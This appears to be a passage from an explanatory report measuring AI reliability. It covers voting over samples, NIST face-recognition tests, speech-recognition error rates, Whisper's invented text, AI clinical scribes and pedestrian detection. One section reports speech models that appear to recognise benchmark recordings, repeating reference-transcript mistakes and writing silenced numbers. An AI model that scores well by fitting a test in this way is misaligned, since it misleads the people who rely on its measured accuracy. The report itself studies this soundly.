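In the middle column, taking nine samples raises reliability from 90% (one nine) to 99.9% (three nines). Each further nine takes four or five more samples, so Karpathy's claim is literally true here.

The last column describes a model that also has a 10% error on single samples, but gets the same 1% of questions wrong every time and makes independent mistakes on the rest. Voting removes nearly all the independent mistakes and none of the repeated ones, so the error can never fall below 1%, and even a thousand samples would not bring accuracy to 99.9%.

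Voting can also increase error. If a model answers a particular yes-or-no question correctly only 40% of the time, a majority vote over nine samples is right only 27% of the time. With more than two possible answers, the right one only has to be more common than any single wrong one. Voting will therefore still pick the right answer from a model that is right 40% of the time if its wrong answers are scattered over many alternatives.

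### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used voting to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 (2²⁰ − 1) moves. In earlier experiments, leading models could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks but nearly always failed with more.

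The team's system, MAKER, splits the puzzle into single moves. For each move, a fresh call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, receives the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position. It returns the next move and the new position. The system keeps sampling until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If a sample is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the chance of choosing wrongly is

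1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^k).

With an error of one in 1,000 per sample, a lead of two gives a wrong decision about once in a million moves, and the chance of finishing the puzzle would be 35%. A lead of three reduces wrong decisions to about one in a billion and raises the chance of finishing to 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. A model that got one move in ten wrong would need a lead of eight for a 95% chance of finishing.

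Splitting the task this finely is essential because long runs of moves are rarely entirely correct. The computation needed for voting therefore grows exponentially with the number of moves per call.

MAKER used a lead of three and solved the puzzle without error. If the moves count as independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 3 × 10⁻⁶ per move by the rule of three, which corresponds to 5.5 nines of reliability.

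The errors were not fully independent, though. When an answer ran past about 700 tokens, its error rate rose from around one in 1,000 to around one in ten, because the model's reasoning had usually become confused. MAKER therefore discarded answers that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Without these filters, the first two votes were both wrong on far more moves than would be expected if errors were independent. One move needed 18 votes because many samples gave the same illegal or mistaken move, of disk 13 instead of disk 2. Meyerson and colleagues found no apparent reason why a few moves were so much harder than the rest.

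Few high-stakes tasks meet the conditions that made this result possible. The researchers supplied the strategy, and the model only had to follow it. Every move had exactly one right answer, so the system could count votes by exact match. The position fitted into a short prompt, and nothing outside the puzzle could change it. A doctor's diagnosis or a lawyer's argument doesn't divide into a million small steps of this kind, and even if it did, someone would first have to work out the steps.

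Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that some important problems may not be divisible in this way. They also tested a more general system, in which the model decided how to split up multiplication problems that a pocket calculator solves without error. The system solved every five-digit problem in the test and about 95% of the six-digit ones, or 1.3 nines.

Shared mistakes limit voting even more in other tasks. Voting can't correct an image classifier that misreads a scan the same way every time, and even different networks often fail on the same rare cases if they were trained on similar data.

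## Face recognition in government testing since 2010

Most public benchmarks fall out of use before they can measure accuracy above 99%. Face recognition has a longer record because the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) kept testing the same task after the best programs became good at it. The task is to find a person's photograph among those of millions of other people.

### How NIST tests

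Developers send NIST finished software, and NIST runs it without seeing how it works. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) covers 203 programs from 51 companies and one university. The main test set holds 26.6 million mugshots of 12.3 million people. Developers never see these pictures, so they cannot train on them.

Verification checks whether two photographs show the same person, as a phone does when it unlocks. Its false match rate (FMR) is the share of pairs of different people that the program accepts as one person. Identification compares one photograph with a gallery of enrolled people. The false negative identification rate (FNIR) is the share of searches for an enrolled person that fail to return that person. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for someone who is not enrolled that return anyone.

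The program gives every face in the gallery a similarity score. Police investigators usually review the highest-scoring faces, whatever the scores. For this use, NIST reports the rank-1 miss rate, which is how often the right face does not come first. An automatic system, such as one that looks for banned drivers among thousands of licence applications, should return only faces that score above a threshold. To test this use, NIST searches for about 331,000 people who are not in the gallery and finds the threshold at which, for example, one in 1,000 of these searches returns a face. It then counts the people in the gallery whom the program misses at that threshold.

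The 2019 miss rates come from 154,549 searches, enough by the rule of three to show a miss rate as low as 0.002%, or 4.7 nines. Most of the benchmarks in earlier sections could not show a rate nearly that low.

### The record since 2010

The table below shows the best measured results. The first three rows use a gallery of 1.6 million people. The other rows use a newer set of mugshots and a gallery of 12 million people, with one recent photograph of each person.

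| Software from | Gallery | Rank-1 misses | Misses at an FPIR of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 1.6 million | about 6% (estimate) | |
| October 2013 | 1.6 million | 4.1% | 9.7% |
| June 2018 | 1.6 million | 0.23% | 1.6% |
| June 2018 | 12 million | 0.45% | 10.7% |
| October 2018 | 12 million | 0.31% | 5.8% |
| early 2021 | 12 million | approaching 0.1% | 3% to 5% |

The second and third rows are the cleanest comparison because *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) repeated the 2013 test exactly. The rank-1 miss rate fell by a factor of 18 in under five years, a gain of 1.25 nines, halving about every 13 months. At the strict threshold, the miss rate fell only sixfold, a gain of 0.8 nines. Progress before 2013 had been slow. Between 2010 and 2013, the Japanese company NEC cut its misses by at most about 30%, and other developers cut theirs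 by around 10%. The 2010 figure in the table is calculated backward from NEC's 30% reduction.

The 2018 report's headline error rates, below 0.2% for the best programs searching 12 million people, apply when the gallery contains every earlier mugshot of each person. With only the latest mugshot, the best rank-1 miss rate was 0.45%.

Part of the later improvement comes from a cleaner test. NIST's staff examined the remaining misses and found clerical errors, side views and pictures of things other than faces. Leaving out the known cases cuts NEC's October 2018 rank-1 miss rate from 0.31% to 0.13%, so more than half of its apparent misses were faults in the test. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2021) used the cleaned photographs. One of the two programs that missed 3% to 5% in 2021 was the NEC program that had missed 5.8% before, so better software cannot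 explain its lower figure. Real police databases also contain bad pictures, and NIST advises users to add an allowance for them to its miss rates.

Recent figures are harder to compare with the earlier ones. In February 2023, the trade publication Biometric Update reported in *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* that the French company Idemia's program had correctly matched 99.88% in the 12-million mugshot test, but it didn't give the threshold. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it ranked first in most scenarios of NIST's latest round, but gave no error rates.

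In a June 2026 talk, NIST's Patrick Grother said that a search will succeed "100% of the time" if the program is recent and among the best, the person is in the gallery, the enrolled photograph is not too old, and the new one is unmanipulated and reasonably good (Grother (2026), *Face Recognition*). This is a rule of thumb rather than a measured rate, and the conditions exclude most known causes of failure. Grother also enrolled his own 2004 portrait among 12 million other people and used ten programs to search for it with other photographs of himself. Even a profile photograph could produce a strong match in first place. But one picture failed to bring up the portrait among the first 50 candidates, and for another only one program found it, in 15th place.

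### How much neural networks contributed

Grother and colleagues attribute the fall in errors after 2013 to convolutional neural networks, the type of network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012. The timing fits, since at least 28 developers had overtaken the best program of 2013 by the middle of 2018. But NIST tests software without access to its inner workings and learned about the change from the developers, so it could not swap one component at a time and measure the effect. NIST also notes that early research networks were trained on about 10,000 people and later ones on about 10 million. The networks were probably necessary for the gain, but the test results don't show how much of it came from them and how much from the extra data.

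### Older photographs and worse cameras

The low miss rates apply to portraits that an attendant took of a cooperative person. Two of the best programs from October 2018 did much worse on other pictures:

| Photographs | Microsoft, rank 1 | Microsoft, FPIR of 0.01 | NEC, rank 1 | NEC, FPIR of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mugshots | 0.3% | 1.2% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Webcam pictures | 1.1% | 4.1% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
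| "Wild" pictures | 3.3% | 34.4% | 8.8% | 38.0% |

The wild pictures are press and amateur photographs from the internet. With a threshold that allowed a false alarm in one search in 100, both programs missed more than a third of the people in them. NIST later added photographs from traveller kiosks, which often cut off part of the face or show people looking down. Grother and colleagues report that even the more accurate programs often missed over 20% of the people in these photographs. Side views are also difficult, but by 2018 a few programs could match them to frontal mugshots almost as well as the best programs of 2010 matched two frontal pictures.

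Face recognition programs also miss more people as the enrolled photographs get older. NIST enrolled the earliest photograph of 3.1 million adults and searched with 10.3 million later ones. At an FPIR of 0.001, a Microsoft program missed 2.7% of people after up to two years and 25.9% after 14 to 18 years, while NEC's rate rose only from 0.7% to 2.7%. Teenagers are harder to recognise as they age. Grother reports that a 2024 program from Clearview AI, which sells face search to police forces, missed 15.5% of girls and 22.3% of boys ten years after they were enrolled in their early teens. He adds that some other programs do much better.

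### Larger galleries and stricter thresholds

A larger gallery hardly affects the rank-1 miss rate. For NEC's best program it rose from 0.26% with 640,000 people to 0.31% with 12 million. NIST describes the growth as a power law,

miss rate = a × N^b,

where N is the number of people enrolled and b is about 0.06 for some of the more accurate programs. A gallery ten times as large then has only about 15% more misses. More people means more lookalikes, but few of them score higher than the right person.

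The threshold matters much more. In June 2018 Microsoft's program failed to put the right person first in 0.45% of searches of the 12-million gallery, but missed 15.8% at an FPIR of 0.001. In most of those misses, it ranked the right person first but with a score below the threshold. For the best programs in 2019 and 2021, misses rose slowly until the threshold limited false alarms to about one search in 400, and then rose steeply. Past that point the threshold has to exclude identical twins, siblings and strangers who look very alike, and it also excludes genuine matches with old or poor photographs. Some of the highest-scoring "false" matches are really the same person, enrolled by the police under two names. NIST says searches with all ten fingerprints do not have this problem.

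### Why one in a million is not enough

Suppose a program wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million. That is six nines per comparison, and good enough for unlocking a phone. But a search of a gallery makes one comparison for every person in it. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that a search for someone who is not enrolled returns at least one false match is

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N.

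While N × FMR is small, this is close to N × FMR. Grother uses the example of a casino that checks visitors against a list of 500 known cheats. The FPIR is 500 in a million, or one in 2,000, so on a day with 10,000 visitors the system raises five false alarms. Larger galleries make the problem much worse:

| People in the gallery | Chance of a false match per search | False alarms in 10,000 searches |
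|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.01 |
| 500 | 0.05% | 5 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 100 |
| 1 million | 63% | 6,300 |
| 12 million | 99.999% | 10,000 |

With 12 million people in the gallery, almost every search returns at least one false match, and the average search returns 12 of them. To limit false alarms to one search in 1,000, the program could wrongly match only about one pair of strangers in 12 billion.

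NIST makes the same calculation from its own results. A false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 0.0025, or one in 400 searches, in a gallery of 26.1 million photographs corresponds to about one false match in 10 billion comparisons. That is ten nines per comparison but 2.6 nines per search. Ten nines would look better than the airliner target, but travellers and shoppers are affected by the error rate per search.

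The formula does not fit every program, because some do not search by making N separate comparisons. Grother notes that the FPIR of some programs stays roughly constant as the gallery grows. A customer therefore has to measure false alarms in actual searches rather than rely on a rate measured on pairs of images.

### Differences between groups of people

A program's false match rate also depends on whose faces it compares. The demographic volume of NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) covered people from 24 countries in seven regions, mostly using country of birth as a stand-in for race. According to Grother's summary, false matches were more common among women, among East Asian and African people, and among the old and the very young. The size of these differences varied substantially between programs.

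NIST still publishes such comparisons on its *FRTE Demographics* page, which has results up to March 2025. It sets each program's threshold to give an overall FMR of 0.00003, or about one in 33,000. It then compares good portraits of different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. This is harder than comparing random strangers, and closer to what happens when someone borrows a similar-looking person's passport.

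Grother gives figures for a 2023 program from the Slovak company Innovatrics at that threshold:

| Pairs of different people | False match rate |
|---|---|
| Polish men aged 20 to 35 | 1 in 16,000 |
| Kenyan women aged 20 or under | 1 in 200 |
| Nigerian women over 65 | 1 in 72 |

The highest of these rates is over 200 times the lowest, a difference of 2.3 nines. These are extreme cases from one program, but large differences also appear in searches. In another test, NIST set thresholds at which about one search in 500 for East European women gave a false match. At its threshold, one program gave a false match in one of every 16 searches for East Asian women.

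False matches happen even with excellent photographs, so better cameras will not remove these differences. NIST says one possible cause is too few faces from a group in the training data. Consistent with this, some Chinese programs have low false match rates on Chinese faces. Missed matches depend more on the photography, such as poor lighting of dark skin or a camera at the wrong height for a very tall person.

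The number of false alarms also depends on who is in the gallery. In a hypothetical example from Grother, a gallery holds 20,000 people from a group with an FMR of one in 100,000 and 80,000 from a group with an FMR of one in 10 million, and no one is falsely matched to someone in the other group. If 1,000 people from each group walk past the camera and none is enrolled, the system raises about 200 false alarms for the first group and 8 for the second. In a real case, the US Federal Trade Commission found that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid's system generated thousands of false matches.

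### What the test says about police searches

When police look for a suspect, they typically ask the program for a fixed number of candidates, such as 50. If the suspect is not in the gallery, the program still returns 50 people, all innocent of that crime, so NIST gives the false positive identification rate (FPIR) of such a search as 100%. The rank-1 miss rate of about 0.1% applies only when the suspect is in the gallery and both pictures are good mugshots. Crime-scene pictures are often closer to the wild pictures than to mugshots.

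Only the person who reviews the list can then prevent a false match, and NIST's search tests do not measure that person's errors. The reviewer's task is hard because the program has picked the most similar faces from among millions. According to Grother, a 2018 comparison found that the best programs were more accurate than trained face examiners, although some examiners made no mistakes. He thinks people may still be better at ruling out a match, such as by noticing a small mark that appears in only one photograph. But the faces that confuse the program are likely to confuse the reviewer too, so their errors are not independent.

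A threshold helps only if investigators keep to it. Grother describes a Clearview search that returns nothing at a threshold of 45, but gives two leads if the investigator lowers it to 42. He recommends checking each lead against other information about the case. He also lists two men whom police wrongly arrested after face searches, Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey. NIST's tables don't measure how common such arrests are, because that depends on how often police search for people who are not enrolled, how often reviewers pick a wrong face, and what other evidence police require before an arrest.

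## Speech recognition: word errors, human parity and invented text

A face search either brings up the right person or doesn't, but a transcript can be partly right. Researchers therefore score speech recognition, the conversion of recorded speech into text, one word at a time. They compare the program's transcript with a reference transcript that a person wrote, and count the words that the program replaced (substitutions, S), left out (deletions, D) or added (insertions, I). If the speaker said N words, the word error rate is

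(S + D + I) / N.

Suppose a doctor says, "She should not take aspirin before the operation tomorrow." Dropping "not" from the transcript reverses the instruction, but it is only one error in nine words, a word error rate of 11%. If the transcript instead reads "She should not take an aspirin before her operation tomorrow", it has two errors and a rate of 22%, though the instruction stays the same.

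People also miss or wrongly insert the word "not". Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017), in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, list the most frequent errors of the best human transcriber in a test by IBM. In 1.6 hours of phone calls, the transcriber left out "not" 13 times and added it 10 times. Some of these errors may come from how the scoring software splits contractions such as "don't".

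A word error rate of 5% is 1.3 nines per word. If errors are independent, a program with that rate transcribes a ten-word sentence perfectly about 60% of the time. The word error rate is also undefined when nobody speaks, because N, the number of words spoken, is then zero.

### Telephone conversations since 2011

The best-known record comes from Switchboard, a collection of phone calls in which American strangers discuss an assigned topic. NIST's test from 2000 contains about 21,400 words spoken by 40 of them.

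| Date | System | Word error rate | Nines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | older statistical method | 23.6% | 0.63 |
| 2011 | Microsoft, deep neural network | 16.1% | 0.79 |
| October 2016 | Microsoft | 5.8% | 1.24 |
| March 2017 | IBM | 5.5% | 1.26 |
| August 2017 | Microsoft | 5.1% | 1.29 |
| by early 2022 | IBM | 4.3% | 1.37 |
| the same IBM system, rescored | IBM | 2.3% | 1.64 |

Frank Seide and colleagues at Microsoft trained both of the 2011 systems on the same speech, so the neural network itself accounts for that gain. The error rate fell from 16.1% to 4.3% in about ten years, so it halved roughly every five years, much more slowly than in face searches or the ImageNet contest.

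The last row comes from *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (Faria, Janin and colleagues, 2022). The researchers hired a linguist to correct the reference transcripts. Most of the corrections undid a quirk of the official software, which changed every "I'm" to "I am", whatever the speaker had said. The researchers also stopped counting errors on hesitations and sounds such as "uh-huh". These changes removed nearly half of IBM's remaining errors.

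Even the corrected figure makes the system look more accurate than it is. IBM's researchers acknowledged that most of the test speakers also appear in the training data and that they had tuned settings on the test itself. The official procedure also gives programs the start and end times of each utterance. Without that information, four commercial services got between 4.5% and 9.7% of the words wrong, measured against the corrected transcripts.

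### The dispute over human parity

Microsoft's claim to have matched human accuracy rests on *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016). An often-quoted human error rate of 4% came from a "personal communication", so the researchers measured human error themselves. They included the test recordings, without comment, in a weekly batch for Microsoft's usual transcription contractor. One person transcribed each recording, and a second listened to it and corrected the transcript.

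The contractor got 5.9% of Switchboard words wrong and Microsoft's program got 5.8%. On CallHome, a harder set of calls between friends and relatives, the figures were 11.3% and 11.0%. The Switchboard difference is about 21 words in 21,400, which could easily be chance.

IBM doubted Microsoft's estimate of human error and commissioned its own test. Three transcribers listened to each recording three or four times and spent 12 to 14 hours on every hour of speech. A senior colleague then checked their work. After the check, their error rates on Switchboard were 5.1%, 5.2% and 5.6%. On CallHome, the best transcriber had an error rate of 6.8%, compared with Microsoft's human figure of 11.3%. Saon and colleagues attribute the difference to their best transcriber leaving out far fewer words.

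IBM's program had a word error rate of 5.5% on Switchboard and 10.3% on CallHome, where it made about 50% more errors than the best human transcriber. Saon's team suggest the rates differ because 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers also appear in the training data, some in as many as eight other conversations. In August 2017 Microsoft reported 5.1% on Switchboard, equal to IBM's best transcriber, but that test did not cover calls between friends.

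The human rate depends heavily on how much care the transcribers take:

| Transcribers | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Extremely careful, several passes (a different phone test) | 4.1% to 4.5% |
| IBM's three, after checking | 5.1% to 5.6% |
| Microsoft's contractor | 5.9% |
| Quick transcription (a different phone test) | 9.6% |
| Four paid services, corrected references | 4.3% to 13.0% |

The first and fourth rows, which Xiong's team quote from earlier work, show how much transcribers differ from one another. If very careful people still disagree on 4% of words, a program's 4% error rate against one person's transcript is weak evidence about which of them is right.

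The paid services in the last row erred mostly by leaving words out. About 97% of the words they wrote were correct at all four, compared with 98% for IBM's system. The two worst services did not label the speakers, which may have lowered their scores. By 2022 a program had overtaken ordinary paid transcription on Switchboard, but most of the speakers in those recordings were also in its training data. Microsoft's contractor is a fair standard for a company that wants to replace such a service, but IBM's careful transcribers are a better one for court records or prescriptions.

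### From audiobooks to meetings

LibriSpeech, an easier test made from audiobook recordings, has a "clean" part and a harder "other" part. In 2015, Baidu's Deep Speech 2 got 5.3% of the words wrong on "clean" and 13.3% on "other", compared with 5.8% and 12.7% for paid human workers. In 2020, Facebook's wav2vec 2.0 got 1.8% and 3.3% wrong.

The widest current comparison is the Open ASR (automatic speech recognition) Leaderboard, which tests systems on public recordings. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) covers 86 systems, with figures up to March 2026. Cohere Transcribe had the lowest average word error rate on short English recordings, at 5.42%. On long recordings, ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 had the lowest, at 7.32%.

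gmagazine, a website that reposted a trade outlet's comparison, breaks the 5.42% down:

| Recordings | Word error rate | Nines |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, clean | 1.25% | 1.9 |
| LibriSpeech, other | 2.37% | 1.6 |
| TED talks | 2.49% | 1.6 |
| Financial meetings | 3.08% | 1.5 |
| European Parliament | 5.87% | 1.2 |
| Meetings | 8.13% | 1.1 |
| Podcasts, YouTube and audiobooks | 9.34% | 1.0 |
| Company earnings calls | 10.86% | 1.0 |

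The same program makes more than six times as many errors in meetings as on clean audiobooks. Later programs have lower averages, but not all of these averages are comparable. One model's average of 5.04% excludes the easy TED talks, and Cohere Transcribe averages 5.84% on the same seven sets.

Distance and noise cause more errors. *FFASR* (Saini, Bezzam and colleagues, 2026) tested current programs on 15,637 recordings, most of which simulate a speaker in a room. The average error rate rose from 4.4% close to the microphone to 41.3% across a room with loud background noise. The simulation seems realistic, because error rates in a real office and its simulated copy differed by only about 1.7 percentage points.

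None of the leaderboard's public test sets focuses on medical speech, although a wrong drug name can matter more than any error in an earnings call.

### Programs that recognise the test

Some of the low error rates on public recordings reflect familiarity with the test. *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition*, by Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird, reports experiments that Hugging Face, which runs the leaderboard, and the voice-AI company Hume carried out on 11 open programs. In one clip from the European Parliament, the speaker says "Thank you, Mr President", but the reference transcript leaves out "Thank you". Six of the 11 programs left it out too. When the researchers played the same sentence in a generic synthetic voice, all 11 included it.

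The programs most closely fitted to the test repeated mistakes in the reference transcripts 18% to 30% of the time. In another experiment, the researchers silenced numbers in LibriSpeech recordings, and some of the best-scoring programs still wrote the missing number about 30% to 40% of the time.

Several programs did this less on new recordings, so guessing from context can't fully explain it. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) describes the new recordings as parliamentary speeches from June 2026 and audiobooks by 14 new readers, all from after the programs' training ended. Programs that write text can also have been trained on a test's sentences without its recordings. *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* (2026) cites a finding that around two thirds of LibriSpeech's test sentences appear in text commonly used to train language models.

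Lebryk and colleagues flagged likely mistakes in about 3% of the words in the parliamentary reference transcripts. Even a perfect program would therefore score only 1.5 nines on that test.

Hugging Face added private recordings in May 2026 to make such fitting harder. They cover scripted and spontaneous speech in American, Australian, British, Canadian and Indian accents (Hugging Face, *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard*, 2026). Zoom's program rose from fourth place to first when the private recordings were included, according to gmagazine.

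### Differences between speakers

In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues ran interviews with Black and white Americans through speech recognition programs from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. On average the programs got 35% of the Black speakers' words wrong and 19% of the white speakers' words. The gap was as large when both groups spoke identical phrases, so the errors came from pronunciation rather than grammar or vocabulary.

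Newer averages don't show whether the gap in error rates between African American and white speakers has closed. The Open ASR Leaderboard's long recordings include CORAAL, a collection of interviews with African American speakers, but no matching interviews with white speakers. Its private section reports one average for American accents and another for all other accents, so it doesn't separate groups within a country.

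### Text that nobody spoke

Word error rates count all mistakes alike, including sentences that the program made up. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) measured how often Whisper, OpenAI's widely used speech recogniser, invents text. Their recordings came from AphasiaBank, which holds interviews with people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They cut nearly 40 hours of speech from 437 people into 13,140 segments of roughly one sentence each.

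Whisper's inventions usually change from one run to the next, so the team transcribed every segment twice, in April and May 2023. They picked out segments where the two versions differed by several words and Whisper had written more than the speaker said, then checked these by hand. This confirmed inventions in 187 segments, or 1.4% of all segments. Across both runs, 312 of about 26,280 transcripts (1.2%) contained an invention. The true rate is probably higher, because the method misses any invention that was the same both times.

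Of the 312 transcripts with invented text, 38% contained something harmful. The researchers classified 19% as containing violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes, 13% as containing false names, relationships or health conditions, and 8% as containing false authority, such as a made-up web address. In one recording, the speaker said that somebody had to call the fire department to rescue a father and a cat, and Whisper added a sentence about a "blood-soaked stroller". Across all transcripts, about one in 220 contained harmful invented text.

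Whisper invented text in 1.7% of segments from people with aphasia and 1.2% of segments from people without it. The researchers suspected pauses, which took up 41% of the recordings of people with aphasia and 15% of the rest. In their statistical model, which adjusts for age, education and other factors, a larger share of silence is associated with more invented text. The effect is modest, and pauses explain only part of the risk, since the model's coefficient implies that going from 15% silence to 41% raises the odds of invented text by about 28%.

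When the team ran the 187 segments again in December 2023, only 12 still produced invented text. Chance cannot explain the drop, since 125 of the 187 had produced invented text in both spring runs. In a random sample of 250 segments, one produced new invented text, but the sample is too small to show much, because one case in 250 is compatible with a rate of up to 1.9%.

Koenecke and colleagues ran the 187 segments through five other companies' services, found no comparable invented text, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But they had chosen those segments because Whisper failed on them, so the comparison could not show whether the other services invent text on other recordings.

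### How a recogniser fills silence

Whisper's encoder turns the sound into lists of numbers, and its decoder uses these to write the transcript one token at a time. Each new token depends on both the sound and the text so far, so the decoder works much like a chatbot that takes a recording as an extra input.

When someone speaks clearly, the sound leaves little doubt about the next word. During a pause or background noise, the audio contains almost no information about it, so the decoder relies on what usually comes next in its training text. Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio, and the text it invents often includes phrases such as "Thank you for watching", which would be natural in video subtitles. After writing one wrong phrase, the decoder continues from it, which makes the inventions worse, according to *Calm-Whisper* (2025). The decoder can also repeat the same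 few words over and over.

This failure is largely invisible to the usual score. If a recording contains no speech, any text is an invention, but the word error rate is undefined. Researchers have to count such cases separately, and their results depend enormously on the recordings:

| Recordings | Programs | Share with invented text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English test speech | six recent models | 0.007% to 0.014% |
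| Speech that mixes languages | the same six | 0.3% to 1.8% |
| Interviews, many with long pauses | Whisper, 2023 | 1.4% |
| Casual, noisy phone calls | Qwen2-Audio and Voxtral | up to 20% |
| No speech | four recent models | 25% to 36% |
| No speech | Whisper large-v3 | 40% to 87% |

The first two rows come from *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026). Its English rates are all either 0.007% or 0.014%, which suggests that each program invented text in one or two of about 14,000 recordings. If so, the 95% upper bound for two such recordings is about 0.045%, or 3.3 nines. This is the section's best speech recognition result, but it applies only to ordinary test recordings.

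The phone-call figure is from *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026), which uses automatic scores to identify invented text, so the figure may include badly misheard speech. For recordings without speech, *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested the four recent models on its own noise files. The lower Whisper figure is from *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), as reported in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). The higher one is from *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026).

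Other companies' programs also invent text. *HALAS* (2026), a collection in which people labelled text invented by modern speech recognisers, reports such text in 21% to 44% of its samples, depending on the program. These rates apply to that collection, not to everyday speech. Every program invented several of the same phrases, including "thank you" and "okay".

Fixes reduce invented text but don't eliminate it. Aparin and colleagues changed the numbers inside Whisper large-v3 as it ran, which cut its rate of invented text on non-speech recordings from 87% to 27%. *Calm-Whisper* reports a cut of over 80% without any loss of accuracy on speech. A simpler fix, which Cohere recommends for its own program, is to use a separate detector to remove silence before transcription. The detector can also remove quiet speech by mistake, leaving those words out of the transcript.

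### Clinical notes

An AI scribe drafts the doctor's note from the audio of a consultation. A speech recogniser transcribes the audio and a language model condenses the transcript, so errors can enter at either stage.

Asgari and colleagues examined 12,999 sentences from notes written by language models, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. They found invented text at a rate of 1.47% and omissions at a rate of 3.45%. They judged that 44% of the inventions could affect diagnosis or treatment. Such inventions occurred in about 0.65% of sentences, or 2.2 nines. If they are independent, 12% of 20-sentence notes would contain at least one.

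Drug names are a particular weakness. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, an AI scribe with a camera recorded simulated interviews about patients' medicines. It made 46 errors across 2,160 pieces of information (2.1%), of which 36 were false entries and 10 were omissions. It recorded the wrong drug in eight cases, and in another it recorded a patient with a prawn allergy as having no known allergies.

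*Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes similar errors at a Dutch-language cardiology clinic. The clinic's AI scribe turned the stomach medicine pantoprazole into "plantenzorg" (plant care), which a doctor would notice at once. After a heart patient described a history of cancer, the scribe wrote that the patient should "continue chemotherapy", an error that would be easier to miss.

Omissions are harder still to catch, because the doctor has to remember what is missing. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six products for family doctors and found omissions in all of them. A scribe can also copy other people's mistakes. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, interpreters made 20 deliberate or scripted errors during simulated visits. One scribe repeated 11 of them in its notes, and another repeated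 12.

Clinics rely on doctors to correct AI-drafted notes before signing them, but few studies check enough notes to find rare errors. In the two-month trial described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and formally evaluated 356. By the rule of three, finding no errors in 356 notes would only show that fewer than about one note in 120 contains an error.

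## Missed objects in tests of driving perception

A self-driving car has to find the people and objects around it before it can avoid them. Neural networks do this task, called perception, using camera images and, in many cars, readings from radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses). In public tests, good networks miss roughly 4% to 10% of clearly visible pedestrians in single images and about half of those who are largely hidden. The danger from a miss depends mostly on whether the network also misses the same person in the next few images.

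### How a detector is scored

A detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a label and a confidence score. The scoring program compares each box with one that a person drew, using the intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area that both boxes cover / area that at least one of them covers.

The usual IoU threshold for a match is 0.5. Two boxes of the same size have an IoU of exactly 0.5 when one is shifted sideways by a third of its width. Each person without a matching box counts as a miss, and any leftover box counts as a false alarm.

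Researchers vary the detector's confidence threshold and plot the miss rate against the number of false alarms per image. *CircleNet* (2022) explains that this comparison suits driving because the limit on acceptable false alarms per image doesn't depend on how many pedestrians are in view. The standard summary, the log-average miss rate, averages the miss rates at nine false-alarm rates, from one per 100 images to one per image.

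Even the strictest of those settings allows a false alarm about every three seconds with a camera that takes 30 images a second. Detectors miss more people at stricter settings. The detector in *Is Faster R-CNN Doing Well for Pedestrian Detection?* (2016) missed 7.3% of pedestrians over the standard range, but 16.8% when the range extended down to one false alarm per 10,000 images.

Tests of 3D detection mostly use mean average precision (mAP). Precision is the share of a detector's boxes that contain real objects, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. Average precision (AP) is the precision averaged over all levels of recall, and mAP is the mean AP over all object classes. Readers cannot work out the miss rate from AP alone, because an AP of about 93% could come from a detector that finds 93% of pedestrians with no false alarms or from one that finds every pedestrian but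 raises some false alarms.

### Pedestrians in single images

The longest record comes from the Caltech benchmark, which uses video from a car driving through Los Angeles. Its main results cover pedestrians who are at least 50 pixels tall and less than 35% hidden, a group labeled "reasonable".

| Date | Miss rate, original labels | Miss rate, corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| December 2014 | 20.9% | |
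| February 2016 | 14.2% | 10.0% |
| July 2016 | 9.6% | 7.3% |
| December 2018 | 6.5% | 4.4% |

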